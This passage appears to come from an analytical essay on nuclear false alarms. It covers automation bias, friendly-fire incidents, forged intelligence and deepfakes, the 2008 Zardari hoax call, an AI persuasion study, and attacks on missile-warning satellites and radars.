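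The system's designers had made it largely automatic so that it could cope with heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The result was what psychologists call automation bias, a readiness to accept a machine's answer without checking it. This was poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, probably destroying all of them.

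Those numbers make even a good classifier unreliable. The real error rate is not public, but suppose the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the whole campaign it would report about four false missiles and the nine real ones, so almost one alarm in three would be caused by a friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators more control, but that might not be enough. The Vincennes crew had plenty of control and used it to override accurate data. In both cases, someone with the authority to stop the firing needed to check the alarm against a separate source.

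### Have the faults gone away?

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other missed by a plane's length or two. Nobody died. The Gettysburg has the same Aegis combat system that the Vincennes used.

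Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that, according to the Navy's investigators, the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The data link that should have shown the jets' positions had been failing, and so had the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, but the crew held an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

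Other checks were also weak that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble and that the ship had reduced its own radar coverage so a helicopter could land. The Navy then discovered that the IFF software fault affected other ships too, so a second ship might not have caught the Gettysburg's mistake.

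U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge their superiors firmly enough. In 1988, the officer who suggested to Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial spoke up once, without changing the outcome. The Navy judged the two captains differently. Fogarty called Rogers's decision prudent, while the Gettysburg investigators called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy removed that captain.

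Three days later, a Russian crew's missiles exploded near an Azerbaijan Airlines jet, which crashed at Aktau. It is not clear what the crew thought they were firing at or which fault caused the error, but the crash shows that such errors still kill civilians.

The cause of a larger incident is also unclear. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, but all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, citing unnamed sources, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

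A single allied fighter pilot shot down three American F-15s over Kuwait, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on high alert. The article reports that investigators were checking whether identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew the Americans' routes. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that in September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

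### How far the comparison with nuclear decisions holds

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot batteries, 2003 | A US president considering launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Very little, so software did most of the work | Less than 10 minutes, by some estimates |
| Who decides | The ship's captain | The battery's crew | The president, after officers at several command posts have judged the data |
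| Independent sensors | One ship's radar and an IFF signal, with another ship's radar nearby | One radar and an unreliable IFF signal | Two kinds, infrared satellites and radar |
| State of war | A gunfight under way | An invasion under way | Peacetime in the alarms of 1979 to 1995 |
| Cost of firing by mistake | 290 dead | Three dead in two incidents | Possibly millions of deaths, and nuclear retaliation |
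| Cost of wrongly holding fire | Possible loss of the ship and crew | A missile strike, perhaps with chemical weapons | Loss of most silo missiles, while submarines at sea survive |

The biggest difference between a captain's decision and a president's is the harm a mistake can do. A captain who wrongly holds his fire may lose his ship, a loss comparable to that of an airliner full of people. Under the rule used earlier for a president, the captain should fire once an attack is somewhat more likely than not, but a president must be much more certain. Rogers reasoned that he had received no proof the aircraft was harmless, and the same reasoning would be reckless in a nuclear command post.

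The shortage of sensors is also a poor guide to nuclear warning, because American warning officers have more than one radar to rely on. They also do not see thousands of friendly missiles on their screens, although they do see tests and space launches.

The way belief spread on the Vincennes is more relevant, because warning officers also share their judgements on a conference call, where others could repeat a confident speaker's mistake and appear to confirm it. This is less likely if each command post checks its own data before hearing the others' judgements.

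Expectations can also make officers more cautious, as they did for Petrov in 1983. But the Vincennes crew expected an F-14, and a single stray code was enough to convince them that they had found one. They then reported that the aircraft was descending when their own data showed it climbing. A deceiver who knew what officers feared might therefore need to forge less sensor data than it would seem, provided that nobody checked the readings closely.

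The officers who handled the false alarm of November 1979 did check the sensor data, but they may have succeeded as much because peacetime kept them calm as because they had better equipment and procedures. We can't tell from the false alarms so far how much each contributed. If a deceiver waited for a conventional war between nuclear states, the officers judging the false attack would already have seen real missiles that day.

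## Could forged intelligence bring on a nuclear crisis without touching a warning system?

Fabricated intelligence can lead officials to expect an attack even in peacetime. It might prompt a government to raise its alert, but its greater effect would come later, if a sensor reported something doubtful. In the earlier worked example, a single satellite alarm meant a 0.01 per cent chance of attack in calm times and about 50 per cent in a severe crisis. A forger who had already convinced officials that they were in a severe crisis would make them much more likely to believe such an alarm, without touching the warning system.

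A forger can target leaders, intelligence analysts or the public. Leaders can act fastest, but their staff control who reaches them. Analysts are easier to reach because their job is to collect material from many places, and a forgery they accept can reach a leader in an official report that doesn't show where it came from. The public cannot launch weapons, but public anger can make it harder for a government to back down. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, point out that nearly any party to a conflict can now make realistic fake audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders.

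### Operation RYaN

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, misled itself without any forged intelligence. For Operation RYaN, its search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, it gave officers abroad lists of things to look for. In London these included blood drives and lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs even when they doubted that an attack was coming, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation.

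A sign such as officials working late is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times, and officials also work late to finish a budget. Collecting more signs of this kind adds little. The reports were also not independent of one another, because the same request from Moscow had prompted them all.

The KGB was still searching when NATO held its Able Archer 83 exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. Staff at NATO headquarters rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. In the scenario, the enemy had invaded several countries and used chemical weapons, and NATO's commander twice asked for permission to fire nuclear weapons. No troops took part in Able Archer itself, but it was the last part of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres that had involved up to 40,000 troops.

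Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, used declassified records to identify features that set the 1983 exercise apart from earlier ones:

- American aircraft flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights, in radio silence.
- Commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one.
- Staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, which included consulting cells in Washington and London.
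- Participants several times called the flights of B-52 bombers "strikes", a slip that they usually corrected quickly.

According to Jones, these features matched signs on the Soviet list for Britain. They were real, but none meant that NATO was about to attack. An exercise is supposed to resemble a war, so a more thorough exercise produces more signs of war. Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary at the time, later said that the line between a realistic exercise and preparations for an attack was "sometimes quite blurred".

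### How frightened was Moscow?

Historians disagree about whether Able Archer alarmed the Soviet leadership. SHAPE, the NATO headquarters that ran the exercise, thinks it did not. Its historian interviewed senior participants in 2006, and none remembered a war scare or an unusual Soviet reaction. Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, who played NATO's supreme commander, said that "no such scare arose at that time". SHAPE also notes that the exercise simulated less nuclear fighting than those of previous years.

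The main evidence on the other side is a US intelligence estimate of May 1984, which reported that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on high alert during the exercise and readied nuclear strike forces. Jones adds that American officials removed references to this reaction from the intelligence reports they gave their allies. If they did, Terry and his colleagues might not have heard about the alert, so their memories are weak evidence that it did not happen.

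The alert does not prove that anyone in Moscow expected an attack that week, because armed forces may raise their readiness as a precaution while a rival exercises nearby. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later headed the Soviet General Staff, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer. He thought the most dangerous exercises were Autumn Forge and Reforger, the airlift of American troops. A senior officer would probably remember a week when he expected nuclear war, so his answer suggests a lasting fear of NATO manoeuvres rather than a sudden crisis in November. On this evidence, some Soviet units probably prepared their nuclear weapons, but the leadership was probably not close to using them.

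Moscow was reacting to true information. A forger who knew what signs the KGB was looking for could have faked the missing ones, such as a supposedly stolen order or a fake recording of a commander, and sent them to people who had instructions to report them.

### Five deceptions and how they ended

| Deception | Main target | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax call to Pakistan's president, November 2008 | Leaders | About 24 hours | The US secretary of state asked the supposed caller |
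| Fake story of an Israeli nuclear threat, December 2016 | The public, and then a minister | Four days, including one after the minister replied | A denial by Israel's defence ministry |
| Deepfake of President Zelensky, March 2022 | Ukrainian soldiers and the public | Less than a day | Zelensky's own video |
| False reports and videos in the India–Pakistan fighting, May 2025 | The public | No single end point; the fighting lasted four days | Separate denials and fact-checks |
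| Imitation of Marco Rubio's voice, 2025 | Foreign ministers and American politicians | A few weeks, from the first contacts to a general warning | A State Department warning |

Of these, only the hoax call is known to have put a nuclear state's forces on alert. It came on 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began their attack on Mumbai. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, reported that President Asif Ali Zardari's staff put the caller through without checking who he was. They should have taken a message, consulted the foreign ministry and rung back. The caller, who said he was India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action.

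Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. Security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one said Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, then called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her that he had spoken only to Pakistan's foreign minister, who confirmed that their conversation had been cordial. The tension had eased by late Saturday evening.

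Even then, it took longer to establish the facts. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes leaked American cables in which an official at India's foreign ministry told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had made the call. The ambassador suspected that she had inferred this from notes Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. The official corrected herself two days later. By then the alert was over, but the same honest mistake on the night of the call would have given Pakistan official confirmation of a threat India had never made.

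In December Pakistan's information minister still insisted that the call had come from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). A year later, investigators gave Dawn a different explanation. They named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Sheikh had a mobile phone in his cell and had first rung Mukherjee's office, pretending to be Pakistan's president. The Indian operator began to verify the call and told him that the minister would be in touch. The investigators concluded that this check had caused the Indian ministry's number to appear, while Sheikh's own calls came from a British SIM card. India's attempt to verify one false call may therefore have helped make another look genuine.

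The investigators were anonymous, and the army's spokesman did not believe their claim that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief. If their account is right, Sheikh, a prisoner, came closer to setting off a catalytic war than any known hacker has. He also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him. Of the three governments he tried, he reached the leader only in the one where staff had skipped the usual procedure.

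The AWD News story of 2016 did not require contact with an official. It appeared on 20 December and attributed the Israeli threat to Moshe Yaalon, according to Egypt Independent's *Duped by fake news story, Pakistani minister threatens nuclear war with Israel*. Yaalon had already left office as Israel's defence minister, which a simple search would have shown. Asif, the Pakistani minister, replied three days after the story appeared and later deleted his message. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* reports that a retired Pakistani diplomat told an interviewer Asif should have consulted the foreign ministry first.

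A fake video of 16 March 2022 showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to stop fighting. On the same day hackers put a similar message on a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker, so anyone who saw both might have taken one as confirmation of the other. Zelensky filmed a short reply calling the messages a childish provocation, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The fake was also crude, with his head on a pale, motionless body. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that it failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply fast, and he warned against assuming that later fakes would be as bad. Ukraine had also prepared its public for such videos, a strategy that Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness praised to Euronews (2022).

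Many false claims spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that had not happened, and an altered video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Each government could check such claims with its own forces, and no public evidence shows that either changed its military plans because of them. The claims were more likely to affect what citizens demanded of their leaders.

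The Rubio case in 2025 resembled the 2008 call, but the impostor used software to produce the voice. Baig, a researcher in Islamabad, recounts for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that someone imitated the US secretary of state to seek information from his counterparts. The impostor reportedly approached three foreign ministers, among others, on the messaging app Signal. The impostor seems to have wanted secrets or access, and the messages did not threaten war. The case is therefore evidence that imitation is now easy, but not that it can cause an alert.

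In 2008, 2016 and 2022, a denial by the supposed speaker or his government was enough to expose the forgery. The denials worked because the forgeries were threats or instructions, which lose their force once the supposed author disowns them. A forged secret plan would be harder to expose with a denial, because a government that really intended a surprise attack would also deny it. Officials would have to look for evidence that the plan was false, such as missile launchers still in their garrisons.

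### Would a government act on a deepfake?

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks forged intelligence might bring on a nuclear crisis without touching a warning system. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Dumbacher (2025) starts from the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Donald Trump looks at deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. She argues that a false video could cause a disaster even if it misled a president for only a few minutes. For example, he might mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an attack.

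She also describes a less direct route. When the warning system detects a threat, officials try to verify it with secret and public sources, and may check foreign news and social media for reports from the ground. Someone who has filled those sites with false footage can therefore influence the check without breaking into any government network. The officials must then decide what to tell their superiors and how to present it.

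Herbert Lin of Stanford University is more concerned with the quantity of false material. His 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, argues that language models let people with little expertise produce misleading text in enormous volumes. *Introduction*, Drollette's (2026) overview of the same issue, quotes Lin's warning that AI could raise nuclear risks by "overloading analysts" and leaving less time for decisions. Lin illustrates this with three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise. In the last, a forger could start from a real exercise, as the KGB did in 1983, and add the signs that were missing.

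Flooding can work even if analysts never accept a single forgery. Suppose that 20 analysts can each check 15 reports a day, and that 200 real reports arrive. They can check everything. If a forger adds 2,000 plausible false reports, the same staff can check 300 of 2,200, or about one in seven. They will miss most of the genuine evidence, including evidence that the other side is not preparing to attack. (The figures are invented, but analysts who cannot quickly sort reports by source would face the same problem.)

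Lin goes further and claims that synthetic content often has more impact than traditional intelligence. The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* reprints the passage. No public case shows synthetic content having that effect on a nuclear decision. The 2008 caller outweighed Pakistan's other sources for a day, but used an ordinary telephone rather than synthetic content.

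The usual reply to both writers is that governments do not rely on public media. A major power has its own satellites, intercepted communications and human agents, and its analysts know that opponents lie. A forged video of generals plotting a strike would not come with the physical signs of one, such as missiles being fuelled or submarines leaving port. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the decision to use a nuclear weapon as the end of a complex process that draws on many systems, and leaders may have days or weeks to decide. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise looks to institutions rather than digital tools for protection against deepfakes. The attempted calls of 2008 support him, since ordinary office procedure stopped two of the three.

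This reply is strongest for the United States and Russia when there is time to check. It is weaker for India and Pakistan, which have fewer satellites and would have much less warning of an attack. Dumbacher also anticipates part of it, writing that policymakers may be more inclined to believe "what their own eyes and devices tell them" than an intelligence assessment. If so, good secret sources protect a country only as long as its leader listens to the people who read them. She wants analysts to label machine-made material and participants in emergency conferences to consider only verified data. She also suggests possibly requiring a period for intelligence officers to validate the evidence behind a decision. That delay would suit a decision based on forged plans but, like Post's proposed consultation rule, would not suit a warning of incoming missiles.

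Private sources can also seem to confirm a forgery if it leads each side to respond to the other's alert, the kind of chain reaction that journalists asked about in 1980. In November 2008 Pakistani officials were already telling journalists that India had put its air force on high alert, while India's foreign secretary assured the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising".

Leaders can also spread false claims themselves to justify a nuclear strike. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. International inspectors went to sites in Ukraine within two weeks and found no sign of such a bomb. Polina Sinovets, whose account Drollette summarises, argues that President Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a tactical nuclear weapon. In her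 view he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while between 20,000 and 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. A leader could order a strike on the basis of such a story while knowing it was false, so secret intelligence disproving it would not stop him.

### How persuasive is AI?

A forger could use AI to argue with officials as well as to imitate people. The best available evidence on the effect of this comes from experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated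 it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than the control conversation. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the humans did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

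AI's advantage seems to come from speed and quantity. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

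That finding somewhat supports Lin's worry about volume, but the setting was very different from a nuclear crisis. The participants were paid volunteers discussing domestic policy with a stranger, and being wrong had no consequences for them. They had no secret sources, no colleagues to consult and no duty to check what they read. Shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also far from convincing a general that another country is about to attack. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system may never reach the people it is meant to persuade.

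Impersonation also works differently from argument. Zardari's staff put the caller through because they believed he was India's external affairs minister, and his threat was alarming for the same reason. The experiments did not test impersonation or speech. AI lost its advantage when it had to write at human speed, so the experiments give no reason to think it would be better than a skilled human impostor on a short phone call.

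The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied from the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is an important limit in politics, but a forger who wants to start a nuclear crisis only needs officials to stay convinced for a few days.

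## Could attacks on warning and communication satellites be mistaken for the start of a nuclear strike?

An attack on a warning satellite can mislead the victim without any forged evidence, because the damage is real and the victim may misjudge its purpose. A country fighting a conventional war might blind its enemy's satellites to get its missiles past the enemy's defences. If the enemy mistook this for the start of a nuclear strike and raised its nuclear alert, or fired, that would be inadvertent escalation, a step towards nuclear use caused by an act not meant to have that effect.

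### Satellites with two jobs

The danger comes from entanglement, the use of the same satellites, radars or networks for both nuclear and conventional operations. The American SBIRS satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect missiles with conventional warheads and alert missile defences to them. According to *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of decision-making in crises, governments once reserved such systems for nuclear command but now also use them in conventional operations because it is convenient and saves money.

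Some communication satellites also serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States has launched five Milstar satellites and six of their successors, called AEHF, to carry orders that must get through in a nuclear war. According to *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (2023), they use one type of signal for missile crews and submarines with nuclear weapons, and a much faster type for conventional ships and aircraft. An enemy who destroyed one of these satellites to cut off the ships would probably disrupt the nuclear orders as well.

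American ground radars are less entangled with conventional warfare. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that only the warning radar at Fylingdales in England was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles. He expected other radars to take on that role if countries built longer-range conventional missiles.

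### Acton's argument

Acton made his main case in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He began with a conventional war in which American defences in Europe or Asia are shooting down conventionally armed Russian or Chinese missiles. To stave off defeat, Moscow or Beijing might attack the warning satellites that alert those defences. Acton calls this an "incidental attack" because the harm to nuclear warning is a side effect. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), he noted that Chinese strategists had advocated such attacks and that Russia was developing ground-based lasers to use against the satellites.

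A country that loses a warning satellite in an attack also loses sight of some of the places from which nuclear missiles might come. General William Shelton, who commanded American military space forces, acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all potential launch areas.

The victim also cannot tell why the attack happened, because a country preparing a nuclear strike would want to blind the same satellites and would give the same innocent explanation.

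Acton describes three pressures that an attack on satellites might create. Leaders might fear losing their nuclear weapons unless they used them soon. They might read the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Or, if they had plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they are fired, known as damage limitation, they might worry that without satellites they would soon lose the chance. Acton later added that he does not believe the United States could disarm Russia or China, but that American officers plan for damage limitation anyway and political leaders may not understand how likely it is to fail. The pressure from damage limitation may be easing in Washington. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) cites an NBC News report that the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy will give damage limitation less weight.

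Hacking could cause similar confusion. A government that finds a hacker in its warning system cannot easily tell whether the hacker is copying data or preparing to shut the system down, so Acton thinks the government might mistake spying for an attack.

### Removing the evidence

Destroying a sensor removes evidence that officers would use to dismiss a false alarm. The attacker does not also have to fake consistent signs of an attack, because a false alarm could occur by chance. American officers considered a possible threat about every five days in 1979, so if the United States lost some of its sensors in a crisis, the next doubtful report might arrive within days.

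In the earlier worked example, a silent radar was strong evidence that a satellite alarm in a crisis was false. A radar that is out of action cannot give that reassurance. If an enemy has just destroyed the radar, officers may also treat this as a sign of what the enemy intends. Suppose they think such an attack is nine times more likely when a nuclear strike is coming than when it is not:

| Radar that should confirm the satellite alarm | Chance of a nuclear attack |
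|---|---|
| Working, and detects nothing | About 1% |
| Out of service for repairs | About 50% |
| Destroyed by the enemy | About 90% |

The figure of nine is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the enemy has been bombing radars for weeks to help its aircraft, the destruction of one more is weak evidence about its nuclear plans, and the chance stays near 50 per cent. Acton's simplest remedy is therefore to make military staffs aware that an attack on their warning sensors may have a conventional purpose. He suggests putting one senior official in charge of this.

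A third party that wanted to set off a catalytic war could exploit the same weakness. It would need to disable a sensor during a crisis between two nuclear states and leave the victim to blame its rival. It would not control how the victim responded, because the victim would know only that it had lost a sensor, unless a separate alarm also reported incoming missiles.

### Why the victim might wait

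In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argue that writers on entanglement rarely explain why a leader would choose nuclear war. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because a leader who fears for his nuclear weapons can negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, send submarines to sea, move mobile missiles or even surrender. If he fires at a country whose own forces would survive, he invites the attack he was trying to avoid. They add that nuclear states have used and threatened dual-purpose systems for decades, including in the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War, without any of this leading to nuclear use.

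This argument works well against the idea that a leader would fire merely because he had lost some satellites, but it is weaker when an alarm follows the loss. A leader who believes that nuclear missiles are already in flight does not think he is starting a nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa also accept that a threatened state might put its forces on alert or let lower-level commanders launch weapons, which could plausibly raise the risk of an accident.

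They doubted that China would react dangerously partly because, in 2021, it lacked a strong warning system and did not seem to plan on firing early. That reason is weaker now because China has since built much of the equipment it would need to launch on warning. Acton thought that if China adopted a launch-on-warning policy, American attacks on its warning sensors could make its leaders fear losing their missiles.

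Backup sensors give a country whose warning satellites are attacked another reason to wait. Without satellites, American officers would still have ground radars, although they would get only about half as much notice of a land-based missile. An enemy that wanted to disable both the satellites and the radars would have to strike sites in places such as Massachusetts and California. Few people would see an attack on American soil as a side effect of a war in Europe or Asia, but an enemy with limited aims would have good reason to avoid one.

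### What Washington and Moscow threaten

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on nuclear "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". As far as Acton knew, the United States had never made this threat explicitly before.

The Biden administration narrowed the wording in 2022 but kept the idea, referring to a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). The second Trump administration does not plan a new posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the first term's declaratory policy, meaning its public position on when it would use nuclear weapons, was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US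 Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August he and the head of STRATCOM said that declaratory policy would not change.

There is some doubt about which wording applies, since the 2022 review is the latest but Colby has endorsed the 2018 one. Each allows but does not require a president to answer an attack on warning satellites with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has not given Congress a full account of its current strategy review. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on 24 November.

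Acton considers the 2018 threat a mistake. An attack on satellites would probably kill nobody, while a nuclear reply could start a war that killed hundreds of millions. Russia or China might therefore assume the president was bluffing and attack anyway, which would force him to back down or carry out the threat. The threat could still discourage an enemy who was unsure whether he was bluffing, but it also gives the president's own advisers reason to think that an attack on a warning sensor might justify nuclear use.

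Russia's 2024 doctrine, which is still in force, has a similar provision. It covers attacks on state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The 2020 version contained much the same condition. TRT World's *What is new about Russia's 'new nuclear doctrine'?* (2024) summarises the current provision more broadly, as covering attacks on critical infrastructure. The provision does not name warning radars, but they could easily fall under it, and it makes no exception for attacks with a conventional purpose.

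### The Viasat hack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat later said that the hackers had entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The attack did not damage the satellite, but tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

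Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so the attack had an obvious conventional motive. The European Union, Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia on 10 May, nearly eleven weeks after the attack. Nobody had to decide within minutes whether the hack was the start of a nuclear strike, because the network was commercial and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. But the hack shows that an attacker can disable satellite communications from the ground and affect users in countries that were not the target. If a network carrying nuclear orders failed in the same way during a crisis, its owner would need to know why much sooner.

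### The drones at Armavir and Orsk

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Armavir, a site in southern Russia with two Voronezh-DM radars that form part of the country's nuclear warning system. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the radars, and The War Zone (2024) described the attack as apparently the first of its kind. Four days later drones attacked another warning radar, a Voronezh-M near Orsk, according to Andreikovets's *GUR drones damaged Russian strategic radars “Voronezh-M” and “Voronezh-DM”* (2024).

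Analysts disagreed about why Ukraine had chosen Armavir. The War Zone suggested that its radars could track the American ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing, which would make the strike an example of what Acton calls an incidental attack. Pavel Podvig doubted this in a post reproduced in Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* (2024). He noted that at the distance of Crimea, about 500 km, the radar cannot detect anything below roughly 20 km. (The formula for a radar's horizon gives the same height.) He added that the radar might not be connected to Russian air defences. Bloomberg's *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024) nevertheless reports that a Ukrainian intelligence source described the site as a tactical military target. An officer with only minutes to judge the motive would find it harder than these outside experts, who could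 not agree after days of study.

Russia did not comment at first, and there is no public evidence that it raised its nuclear alert in response. The online inventory *Early warning* lists the radars at both sites as operational in 2026. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russia's strategic forces directly, and Russia again did not use nuclear weapons.

These cases support Kroenig and Massa. Russia had a written condition that it could have cited in 2024 and again in 2025, but it kept the war conventional. However, Ukraine had no nuclear missiles to follow the drones, so Russian leaders had little reason to fear a disarming strike. The damaged Armavir radar also faced southwest, away from the northern route that missiles from the American silos would take. According to Kimball, an unnamed American official still worried that damage to the radars could harm strategic stability between Russia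 and the United States. If American missiles had hit the same sites during a war between the two countries, Russian officers would have had to take the possibility of a nuclear strike much more seriously.

### Iran's attacks on radars in the Gulf

Iran attacked a large American-built warning radar in Qatar on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with the United States and Israel. The United States also uses this type of radar, the AN/FPS-132, to watch for nuclear missiles. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed it with a missile, but Ynetnews reports that a drone was more likely. Qatar confirmed that a drone had targeted a warning radar, according to War Defence News' *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* (2026). Satellite images indicate damage to one face of the radar, but The Aviationist (2026) cautioned in April that the images were not enough to determine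 the full extent of the damage or whether the radar still worked.

Iran also targeted communications and radar equipment that supports American forces. In June 2025 it destroyed the dome over a secure communications terminal at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. In 2026 it wrecked satellite terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain and targeted missile-defence radars in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Space Review. A *Washington Post* analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in May counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites in the region.

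Iran's motive closely fits the first step in Acton's argument. Iran was firing conventional missiles at the Gulf states, and the Qatari radar could help warn of them. The later steps did not follow, and there is no public evidence that the United States considered a nuclear response. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American officers could rule out a nuclear strike whatever happened to the radar. The attack was therefore less likely to be misread than one in the situation that worries Acton, in which both sides have nuclear weapons and either might be about to use them.

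### Would more satellites reduce the danger?

In 2018 Acton proposed putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes, as the United States had done with a communication system during the Cold War. Each sensor would be less capable than a large dedicated satellite, but the network could survive many more attacks. In *Orbital Vigilance* (2022), Stone likewise urged the Pentagon to spread missile warning across several orbits. The Space Force's planned fleets in low and medium orbits follow this approach on a larger scale.

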